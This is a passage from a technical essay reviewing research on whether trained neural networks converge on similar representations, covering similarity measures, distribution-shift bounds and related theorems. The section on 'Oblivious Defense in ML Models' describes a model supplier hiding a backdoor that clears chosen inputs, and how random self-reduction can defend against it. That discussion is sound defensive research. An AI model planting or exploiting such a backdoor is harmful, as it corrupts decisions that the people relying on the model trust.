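The mismatch between the embeddings comes from labels to which both networks assign very low probability, not from the rare regions of inputs discussed earlier. In the construction, the KL divergence approaches zero on every input, while the embeddings fail to match on ordinary ones. For example, two networks might assign the same high probability to "cat" for a photograph. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "spaceship" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The networks rank "dog" and "spaceship" in opposite orders, but the KL divergence between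 them is only about 0.000007.

If each input in a dataset has only one correct label, both of the constructed classifiers can come arbitrarily close to zero loss. A low loss therefore can't by itself ensure that two networks have similar representations. Any tendency towards similarity must come from something else, such as the architecture or the way training proceeds.

The disagreement score for the constructed pair would be zero if the translation did not have to be linear. A rule that identifies an embedding's cluster and rotates the embedding by that cluster's angle would translate between the two classifiers. A defender of convergence could fairly object that the classifiers differ only because such rules are excluded. But the rule requires a separate angle for each label, and researchers often read concepts from a network with a linear probe, a small classifier that draws a flat boundary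 through the representations. A concept that covers two labels may be easy for a probe to find when their clusters are neighbours and impossible when they are on opposite sides of the circle.

### A stricter distance between predictions

Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between networks' predictions that does limit how much their representations can differ. For each label, it rescales the logarithms of the two networks' probabilities and measures how much their difference varies from input to input. The distance is at least as large as the largest of these values. Because it doesn't weight the logarithms by probability, it counts the thousandfold disagreements about dogs and spaceships in full. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε.

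The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions. That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The bound is probably too pessimistic, since dissimilarity grew much more slowly than the bound in tests. The distance takes the worst case over labels, but for the embeddings it averages over inputs, so it can miss rare disagreements.

A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the networks' inner products (their "logits"). A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation. KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no label's probability falls below some τ, but the squared distance can be up to 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000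 and this factor is at least 23 million, so the guarantee from KL divergence is useless in practice.

The same paper shows that one network can closely imitate another's classifications without representing human concepts in the same way. The researchers trained "teacher" networks to classify images of birds from 33 classes, and to do so in a way that let linear probes read an attribute such as crest colour from the last layer. They then trained "student" networks to imitate the teachers' label probabilities. Students that minimised KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than their teachers (93% against 91%), but probes found the right attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teachers and 3% for guessing. Probes found it 72–75% of the time in students that matched the logits instead. The last layer had only ten dimensions, and the concepts may have survived in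 a form that linear probes can't read.

### Differences that arise in training

Hand-built pairs don't show whether training ever produces anything similar. In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a new random seed each time. Automobiles were next to trucks in all ten networks, and cats were next to dogs. Airplanes were next to birds in only five, and frogs were between them in four others. Two of the networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a canonical correlation of only 0.55.

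This resembles the shuffled clusters of the theorem but isn't an instance of them, because the two networks made quite different predictions (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1), even though they performed equally well. Two dimensions also force ten clusters into a ring, where each has only two neighbours. In nine dimensions all ten could be equally far apart, and swapping two of them would then be a linear change. A language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so its tokens can't all be equally far apart, though they are much less cramped than ten clusters in two dimensions.

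Their synthetic experiment gives some support to convergence. They trained small networks to label points on a plane by angle, with twenty seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar representations and, by the stricter distance, more similar predictions. The spread between seeds also shrank with width.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether later training erases the effects of earlier training. The two small networks in each pair started with identical weights and learned to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. One learned 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and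 were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by 0.139 on average, on a scale based on CKA, a standard similarity index, where 0 means perfect similarity. The two networks in a pair also gave different answers on about 3.1% of digits.

Longer training didn't remove the difference. In five pairs trained for 50,000 updates, it was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end. It also appeared when both early tasks used all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were rotated (0.162).

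Mutlu found that the two representations carried nearly the same information about the digits. The accuracy of new linear probes trained on 500 examples per class differed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point between them. The networks' predictions had converged less than their accuracies suggest. After 10,000 updates each network got about 1.5% of digits wrong, so two networks could disagree on at most about 3%. They disagreed on 2.7%, so they seem to have made mostly different mistakes. The study gives no score for pairs that differ only in their random seed, so it is hard to judge whether a score of 0.139 is large.

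A difference that is harmless on familiar data may matter in a new task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 networks reached 0.30.

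To test whether the representations were responsible, Yang and Park trained two of the poor networks to copy a hidden layer of one of the best. This raised their accuracy on mixed examples to 0.28 and 0.27. Copying the same network's predictions instead left accuracy at about 0.07, even though the predictions became more alike. The result was similar for two small language models from the public Pythia set, each available in ten runs that differ only in random seed. For the weakest 160-million-parameter run, copying a deep layer from a strong run raised accuracy on two-step questions from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that held the run's own representation steady reached 0.26.

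### How common the exceptions are

The claim that every good learner forms the same representation is false for these networks, at least if translations between representations must be linear. Changing the random seed can be enough to produce an exception. In the city experiment, the useful representation was the exception. But that experiment used an artificial world, and the largest network in any of these experiments had 410 million parameters, which is small for a language model.

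Some evidence, including the result on wider networks, suggests that agreement increases with scale. Roeder and colleagues also found that representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. But estimating how often a large model departs from the rest would require many separate training runs, which are expensive. Even if all twenty runs in a sample agreed, the true share of exceptions could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

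## When agreement on most inputs extends to all of them

Sampling more networks or more inputs can make exceptions look rarer, but it cannot rule them out. Extending agreement from most inputs to all of them requires knowing something about the functions the learners compute or about where the inputs come from. In a few cases, a handful of tests is enough with this knowledge.

### Functions that cannot differ in only one place

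Take the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and do arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Because 101 is prime, division also works, and the numbers form a finite field F with |F| = 101 elements. Suppose that two learners' answers are both polynomials of degree at most d = 10 in the input x. If the polynomials differ, subtracting one from the other leaves a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 10, which equals zero at no more than 10 points. So the learners agree on at most

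d/|F| = 10/101

of the inputs, or about 9.9%. If they agree on any 11 inputs, they agree on all 101.

Rao shows in the course notes *Lecture 11* (2022) that the same fraction applies to polynomials in many variables. So if two learners of this kind differ at all, they differ on most inputs, and ten random tests will all miss the difference less than once in ten billion times. Arbitrary learners can differ on only one input in a million, and finding such a difference takes millions of tests.

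This works only if both learners compute exact polynomials of low degree. Changing one value of a degree-10 polynomial in one variable produces another polynomial, but one of degree 100. The bound then allows the two functions to agree on 100 of the 101 inputs, as they do here.

Random self-reduction can deal with a learner that has such exceptions. *Lecture 17* (Rao, 2024) illustrates it with the permanent of a square grid of numbers. The permanent of a 10-by-10 grid is the sum of all products of ten entries, one from each row and each column, so it is a polynomial of degree 10 in the entries. Suppose a program computes permanents modulo 101 correctly except on 1 grid in 33, and an adversary who knows the exceptions asks for the permanent of a grid M.

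We can find the permanent of M without running the program on M itself. We fill a second grid R with random numbers and run the program on M + R, M + 2R and so on up to M + 11R. Each of these grids, taken alone, is completely random, so the program gets it wrong with probability at most 1/33, however carefully the adversary chose M. The probability of any error among the 11 answers is then at most 11 × 1/33 = 1/3. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial of degree at most 10 in t, so 11 correct values determine it, and setting t = 0 gives the permanent of M. If we repeat the procedure 101 times with new random grids and take the most common answer, that answer is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

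*Lecture 16* (Sudan, Redlich and Saraf, 2007) credits Beaver and Feigenbaum, and Lipton, with first studying the problem. The method lets the user work out the right answer for M from the program's other answers, provided that the user knows the degree and can ask about any grid. The program itself still gives the wrong answer for M.

### Whether learned concepts have this structure

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, adapted random self-reduction to machine learning. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is accurate on average, but its supplier may have hidden a backdoor that clears returns of the supplier's choosing. The authority wants a reliable answer for one return, x*, without determining whether the model has a backdoor.

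Suppose the right answer is close to a linear function of the n numbers in a return, and returns are spread evenly over a convex region (one with no holes or dents). To estimate the right answer for a return x*, the authority picks a random return x, then a second return x′ on the line from x* through x. It chooses x′ so that x′, taken alone, is also evenly spread over the region. A straight line through the model's answers at x and x′ gives an estimate for x*, and the median of many of these estimates is hard for the supplier to corrupt. The guarantee holds for every x*, and the number of questions doesn't depend on n.

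However, the model must already be very accurate on most inputs. For the final answer to be within δ of the truth everywhere, the model must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With n = 1,000 features and δ = 0.1, that is an error of 0.000005. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface, so x and x′ both tend to land near the far end of the line, close together. Small errors there become large ones when the line is extended back to x*. If the truth is a polynomial of degree d, the loss of accuracy is a factor of roughly (nd²)^d, which for 1,000 features and degree 2 is about 16 million.

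Goldwasser and colleagues also consider yes-or-no concepts that a short decision tree can decide. If ten questions are always enough to classify an input with 1,024 yes-or-no features, their theorem applies only when the model errs on at most about one input in 38 million. Even then, the cleaned-up model is free of the supplier's influence but guaranteed to be accurate only on average.

All of these results assume that the right answers follow some pattern. They assume nothing about the model except its average accuracy, which the buyer can check by sampling. Without a pattern in the right answers, asking the model about some inputs reveals nothing about the others. More generally, cryptographic results show that ordinary testing can miss differences on selected inputs.

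It seems unlikely that a concept such as "dog" is a polynomial of low degree in the pixels of a photograph. Even if it were, almost all the images on a random line through a photograph look like static, and agreement on photographs doesn't show that learners agree on those. The last layer of a language model does have linear structure, which let Roeder and colleagues prove that identical predictions imply matching embeddings. But the mapping from the text to that layer has no comparable structure, and an adversary chooses the text.

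Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and compute a flat (affine) function in each. Such a network can follow a curve closely where it has data. One with ten hidden units, trained on x² between −1 and 4, was off by at most 0.27 in that range. Beyond the data, its last piece continues in a straight line. Even if that piece matched the height and slope of x² at 4, the network would predict 64 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Two networks whose last pieces have slightly different slopes could agree well on the training range, but the gap between their predictions would grow without limit beyond it.

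The word "only" seems too strong if one can tolerate small errors, since the error in the same example is just 0.01 at x = 4.1. Rocha and colleagues also accept that these networks extrapolate straight-line relationships correctly if the training data is varied enough, because the structures match in that case. But their results suggest caution about agreement far from the data. On one test function, the exact rule could answer 56.3% of distant queries from the training data alone, while ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on the same queries. People usually treat an ensemble as confident when its members agree, so similar networks may agree because they share a limitation.

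### Inputs from a shifted distribution

Without knowing anything about the learners, one may still know that the inputs have changed only to a limited extent. Let P be the reference distribution and Q the distribution of inputs in use. If no input is more than C times as probable under Q as under P, then average disagreement grows by at most the same factor:

E_Q[D] ≤ C × E_P[D].

The average under Q is the sum of Q(x) × D(x) over all inputs. Since D is never negative, each term is at most C × P(x) × D(x), and adding up these bounds gives the right-hand side.

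Suppose a hospital finds an average disagreement of 0.001 between a model and its doctors on what counts as pneumonia, using a sample in which 5% of the patients were children. It then moves the model to a children's ward, whose patients resemble the children in the sample. C is 20, because children are 20 times as common on the ward as in the sample. Average disagreement on the ward is therefore at most 0.02, and it reaches 0.02 if all the original disagreement was about children. The bound can also be adjusted to allow for a few new kinds of case. If 1% of the ward's patients have conditions that nobody in the sample had, they add at most 0.01, because D can't exceed 1.

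This is still a bound on an average, and it becomes useless once C reaches 1 divided by the original average, here 1,000. An adversary who sends only inputs from a one-in-a-million region makes C at least a million. (Picking the best of n random draws keeps C at or below n, which matters for systems that optimise mildly.)

C can also become large without an adversary. Suppose each token can be up to 1.1 times as probable in new text as in the reference text, given the tokens before it. For a passage of 100 tokens, C can then be as high as 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. With an average disagreement of 0.001, the bound stops ruling anything out after about 72 tokens. Bounded shift therefore looks most useful when the mix of familiar cases changes, as on the children's ward, and much less useful when every part of a long input can change a little.

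### Smooth disagreement

If D can't change abruptly, then a place where two learners disagree must have neighbours where they also disagree, and a test can find those. Describe each input by k numbers between 0 and 1, and let the distance between two inputs be the largest difference in any one of these numbers. Suppose D changes by at most L times the distance. If every possible input is within r of one that somebody has tested, then

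max over x of D(x) ≤ (largest D among the tested inputs) + L × r.

This is a worst-case guarantee, since it covers selected inputs too. But with L = 1 and r = 0.05, the tests have to form a grid with a spacing of 0.1, which takes 10^k tests for inputs of k numbers. Inputs of two numbers need 100 tests and inputs of ten need ten billion, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers.

The same problem arises when only the average is known. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly, L = 1, and D equals t at some input. Then D is at least t − r at every input within distance r of that one, and for r up to 1 these inputs make up at least r^k of the total. Adding up over all distances gives an average of at least t^(k+1)/(k+1). If the average is 0.001, D can't exceed about 0.045 anywhere when k = 1, or 0.14 when k = 2. At k = 9 the same average allows D to reach 0.63 at some input, and at k = 3,072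 it allows complete disagreement.

A limit on curvature helps a little. Rocha and colleagues explain that a flat piece of width h misses a curved target by an amount proportional to h². Approximating the target to within ε everywhere therefore takes on the order of ε^(−k/2) pieces. For ε = 0.01 that is about 10^k, compared with 100^k if we know only how steep the function is. Both numbers grow exponentially with k.

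Real photographs may vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, in which case a much smaller grid would cover them. But a selected input need not resemble a photograph, so the smaller grid might not cover it. Nobody knows a useful value of L for a large network, although adversarial training aims to reduce L around ordinary inputs.

Averaging a function over random noise can make it smooth. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, used this to connect typical and worst-case changes to a language model's parameters. When they moved the parameters of three models in random directions, scores on tests of language, mathematics, coding and safety hardly changed up to a certain distance, and then collapsed. They call the flat area the "most-case" basin. They also used optimisation to search for the worst direction, and scores collapsed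 almost at once along it.

Their theorem bounds the worst direction by the typical one. Let p be a model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when each parameter receives random noise with standard deviation σ. After any change of length s to the parameters, including the worst one, the average score with noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, they estimated p to be at least 0.9 on a safety test with σ = 0.003. The bound then keeps the average score above 0.5 for any change of length up to about 0.0038.

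The random noise moves the parameters by a distance of about 250, so typical changes can be more than 60,000 times as long as the longest worst-case change the guarantee covers. Chen and colleagues found that they could easily widen the basin of a smaller model, but this would not close the gap, because the ratio between the two lengths depends on p and the number of parameters, not on σ. The guarantee also applies only to the model with noise added, and the cliff remains in the original model.

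The result can be extended to inputs by treating a change of token as a change to the parameters that encode tokens. Only a small fraction of substitutions are close enough for the guarantee to apply, such as the same word with and without a space in front. Goldwasser and colleagues point out another weakness of smoothing over inputs. Someone who plants a backdoor can corrupt the outputs for every input near the target, so averaging over them also gives the wrong answer.

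### Competence under every shift

Another approach starts from what a learner can do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes good decisions under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The environment consists of variables that influence one another, such as diseases and symptoms. The agent observes some of them and makes one decision. Its score depends on that decision and the state of the environment. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that depends only on that variable's value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with given probabilities.

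An agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best achievable one. The theorem assumes that regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments the theorem covers, the agent's decisions then determine a causal model in which every conditional probability is within γ(δ) of the truth. The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

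The proof relies on finding mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must declare, without any test, whether a patient has a disease, and scores 1 if it is right. Let p be the unknown proportion of patients who have the disease. If an intervention gives the patient the disease with probability q, the patient is ill with probability q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent switches from "healthy" to "ill" when this probability passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch slightly too early or too late, making the estimate of p wrong by at most about 0.016. Richens and Everitt show that similar switching points also reveal the causal links, except for some weak ones when regret is above zero.

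So if two agents both meet the condition, their models differ by at most 2γ(δ) on every conditional probability. This holds for every learner in the class, whatever its architecture. It holds even if the agent's internals are scrambled, because the method uses only the agent's decisions. For the same reason, the method doesn't show how the agent represents anything.

The theorem covers only tasks where the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classification. It assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place, but it extends to agents that cope without being told, since they would also cope with the information. The shifts don't include new variables, biased selection of data or changes of goal. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of an outcome and never its average. The theorem applies only to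 variables that influence the agent's score, so the two pixel players with different goals could both satisfy it and still have different concepts.

This strong conclusion depends on an equally strong premise, that the agent does well under *every* mixture. Testing an agent on a sample of shifts does not establish this.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced shifts in the environment with a range of goals. Their agent can see the whole state of its environment, and its actions do affect what happens next. It pursues goals made up of as many as n steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals, one can recover the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

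√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.02, so the agent's world model may give the event a probability of zero. For a one-in-a-million event, n must exceed two million before the error bound is as small as the probability itself. Richens and colleagues accept that agents need not learn rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have a world model of this kind.

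In their experiments, every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell in proportion to 1/√n. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a result of this kind. If regret averages δ̄ over a set of test goals, then the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

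t/√n + δ̄/c,

plus a term of order 1/n. One valid choice of the constants is t = √3 and c = 2/3, which gives about 0.032 for n = 10,000 and δ̄ = 0.01. The environment in the experiments had 20 states and 5 actions, and so 2,000 probabilities to learn. In an environment of that size, an agent could be completely wrong about where one action leads from one state, and this would add only 0.001 to the average. Replacing "every goal" with "the average goal" in the premise has the same effect on the conclusion.

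Nayebi also proves a form of convergence for agents that can't see the whole state and must rely on memory. Suppose two agents face the same distribution of tasks, their regret approaches zero, and neither remembers any distinction that the tasks don't require. Then each agent's memory state is a function of the other's. This is guaranteed only for histories that the evaluation includes, and the agents may treat any other history in completely different ways.

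## Similarity measured on sampled data

Nobody can check the premises of these theorems for a large network, so most evidence about real networks comes from running two trained networks on the same sample of inputs and calculating how alike their representations are. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study of this kind, found that several image networks reliably learned some of the same features, but that other features appeared in one network and not another. Later researchers have mostly calculated a single similarity score for a whole layer.

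### Two measures of similarity

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two networks arrange a set of inputs in the same overall shape. Let X be a table with one row for each input and one column for each number in the first network's representation, and let Y be the same table for the second network. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change the score.

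Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the overall shape. For each input i, one lists the k inputs that each network places closest to it, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and counts how many appear in both lists:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Suppose two networks each represent six pictures by a single number.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
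| A | 9 | 10 | 12 | −9 | −10 | −12 |
| B | 9 | 12 | 10 | −9 | −12 | −10 |

With one number per picture, CKA is the squared correlation, here (642/650)² or about 0.98. But network A puts the cat closest to the dog, and network B puts it closest to the horse. No picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is zero. For k = 2 it is 1, because in both networks each picture's two nearest neighbours are the other two in its category. The networks separate animals from vehicles in the same way but differ in which pictures are closest within each category, so the score depends on which of these the measure captures.

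Both scores summarise a whole sample, so they can support only claims about the average case over inputs from the sampled distribution. Unlike the disagreement score D, they don't involve fitting a translation. Two networks with few shared neighbours might still translate into each other by a function that stretches some directions and shrinks others.

### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

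Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, and ran image networks on the images and language models on the captions. Better language models shared more of each item's 10 nearest neighbours with the image networks, but the trend was very weak when similarity was measured with CKA. Other researchers have since stated the hypothesis in much stronger terms than this evidence supports. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) presents it as the claim that every method of learning representations should arrive at the same one, up to some transformation.

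Even unrelated representations score above zero. For neighbour overlap, the expected score with k neighbours and n inputs is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 here and doesn't depend on network size. For CKA, the expected score grows with the number of dimensions. Two tables of independent random numbers score about 0.5 if they have as many columns (dimensions) as rows (inputs). Larger networks tend to have wider layers, so their CKA can rise even if they have nothing more in common. Huh and colleagues also reported the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so their best score can be higher by chance.

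Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026). They repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the best score over all layers each time. They set τ to the value that about 95% of the shuffled scores fall below. The calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero when the real score is below τ. Across 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, calibration cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

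In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) objected in April that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not very local. Two networks may pick the same neighbour only because such a small collection contains nothing closer. When they searched among 15 million images and captions instead, the proportion of neighbours shared by one image network and one language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a large collection, the image network might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make of car.

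Pairs of networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between images and text also held steady when k was set to 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that image and language networks share only coarse structure. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend when ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continues on two older benchmarks.

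Some of their own results don't fit a simple split between shared outlines and unshared detail. They also correlated the distances between images in one network with the distances between the captions in another. Over all images, this correlation was 51–58% as high as the correlation between two image networks. Within single classes of object, where only fine differences remain, it was 77–85% as high.

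*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that the February comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This overlap also generally grew with model size after calibration. Requiring the lengths of shared links to match lowered the local and global scores about equally. When a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to 0.39, the scores fell to 35–39% of their original values. Some fall was inevitable under a stricter rule, but the growth with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter.

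Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that much of the conflict comes from the settings each group chose. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the image and language networks shared. So the global measure mostly repeats the local one with k = 1.

Their objection to the February result concerns the best score over layers. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.60 and its shuffled threshold is 0.30, which gives a calibrated score of 0.43. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.65, but one of its other layers is so high-dimensional that the threshold rises to 0.45. Its calibrated score is 0.36, so calibration reverses the order of the two models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer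 in advance, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

These trends look fragile, whichever side of the argument they support. The LLaMA-1 result rests on three model sizes, too few to rule out chance. In another family, changing only the normalisation of the representations reversed the trend, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

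The two groups disagree less about the shrinking overlap than they seem to. Shi and colleagues attribute it at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours are closer in a larger collection, which makes the test finer. But they also found that doubling the number of inputs typically cut overlap by about a third for an image network and a language model, by 14% for two image networks, and by less than 1% for two copies of a language model trained from different random seeds. A finer test evidently lowers overlap most for pairs that learned from different kinds of data.

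### Hard problems and late layers

An average over a dataset can also hide differences between groups of inputs. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 16 language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Across the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, mean CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of these models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that ten or more solved. The models' representations were therefore more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong. The gap was about the same with the two largest models included.

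Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, while science questions can be answered correctly in many ways. They say they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. The gap for common sense was only 0.007, so science and common misconceptions account for most of the overall pattern.

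Chance may account for a good part of each of these raw CKA scores, because each group has only about 200 problems and the representations have more than a thousand dimensions. The comparison between hard and easy problems is probably more reliable than the scores. Neighbour overlap, which is much less prone to this inflation, was also higher on hard problems (0.645, compared with 0.584 on easy ones).

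Similarity differed more between earlier and later layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that language models encode problems in similar ways and then work out their answers differently.

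Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, seem to have found the opposite. They fitted a linear map (plus a constant shift) from one language model's representations to another's, and found the models compatible only in the last one or two layers. Both results can be true, because CKA allows only rotation and uniform scaling, while a fitted map can stretch the directions that matter for the output and ignore the rest. The late layers also prepare a choice among tokens, and different models have different vocabularies. Gorbett and Jana could sometimes generate fluent text by passing one model's last hidden layer through another's output stage. As the difference in vocabularies would suggest, this worked much better when the two models divided text into similar tokens.

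As a control, Usama and Chang measured untrained networks with random parameters. These networks had a mean CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained networks, and their neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that a shared architecture makes networks similar to begin with and that training makes them less similar. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so a high score can't by itself be evidence of shared ones. Presumably two untrained networks can still place problems with similar wording close together.

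They also tested whether the information that models share affects their answers. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another's with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 63% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the test. These results are weak evidence that the models share a signal and even weaker evidence that it affects their answers.

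### Agreement on one input at a time

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, came closest to measuring the disagreement score. They rotated the representations of many networks to fit a common average on one set of inputs, kept those rotations fixed, and measured how closely the networks agreed on each new input. For a new photograph, the closest of 5,000 candidates in another network was the same photograph in 64–87% of cases, depending on the network. This is far better than guessing, but even the best network failed in 13% of cases.

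The networks agreed most on clear, typical images and least on cluttered, ambiguous or unusual ones. Language models agreed most on plain sentences about everyday scenes and least on technical statements, fragments and stray text from web pages. More predictable sentences had more consistent representations, with a modest partial correlation of 0.19 after controlling for word frequency and meaning. Representations were also slightly more consistent for sentences about mental states than for others (0.15).

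The images on which convolutional networks (an older design for vision) disagreed with one another were mostly the same ones on which transformers disagreed, and the same was true of large and small networks. Adding more networks of these kinds would therefore tend to reveal disagreement on the same images. The pattern in untrained image networks was largely unrelated, so this result, unlike a high raw CKA, seems to come from learning.

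Agreement among networks on an image had no significant relation to how easily people recognised, named or remembered it. Saha and colleagues also compared brain scans of four people looking at photographs, and the images on which these people's visual areas agreed were mostly not the ones on which networks agreed. Brain scans are noisy and four people is a small sample, but someone looking for human concepts in a network can't assume they will be there wherever networks agree.

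Language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into vectors for search and similar tasks) agree less on rarer words. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared them on common English words, in groups of 500, and then on steadily rarer ones. The loss in neighbour overlap was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is how often a word occurs, so a word that is 100 times rarer loses ten times as much overlap. Errors in estimating a quantity grow in the same way as the number of examples falls. The pattern held among single-token words and within single parts of speech. Bangachev and colleagues expect hardly any agreement on inputs far outside the training data.

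*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that CKA also differed between test data resembling the training data and test data from other sources, and suggests that representations vary more on the latter. More overlap between two models' training sets raised their similarity on both kinds of data. If so, some of the agreement between commercial models may come from training on the same web pages.

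### The spread across pairs of networks

Averaging over pairs of models can obscure as much variation as averaging over inputs. Gorbett and Jana found CKA values from 0.595 to 0.881 between widely used text-embedding models. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), correlations between the distances in different vision models were typically 0.2 to 0.5, and became much higher after researchers adjusted the models to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Among language models, according to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), similarity is greater for sentences in closely related languages, and depends on the layer, the quality of the model and how much relevant data it was trained on.

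The performance of fitted translations varies less than these scores suggest. Gorbett and Jana trained a classifier on one model's representations, then gave it another model's representations, translated by a linear map. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in 15 of 16 cases and by 5.8 points in the other, which involved sorting questions by type. A translation can therefore preserve the information a particular classifier uses even when the overall shapes of the representations differ, at least on test inputs from the same source as the training inputs.

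Bangachev and colleagues examined all 435 pairs of 30 representations. Pairs trained on text alone were more alike than pairs of one image and one text representation, and similarity increased with the amount of data used to train the less well-trained member. Masked autoencoders, which are image models trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, were unusually dissimilar to the others. Most of this gap closed when the researchers first broke each representation down into a small number of active features. The gap may therefore have been a difference in format more than in content, but anyone who compared only the original representations would have counted these models as exceptions.

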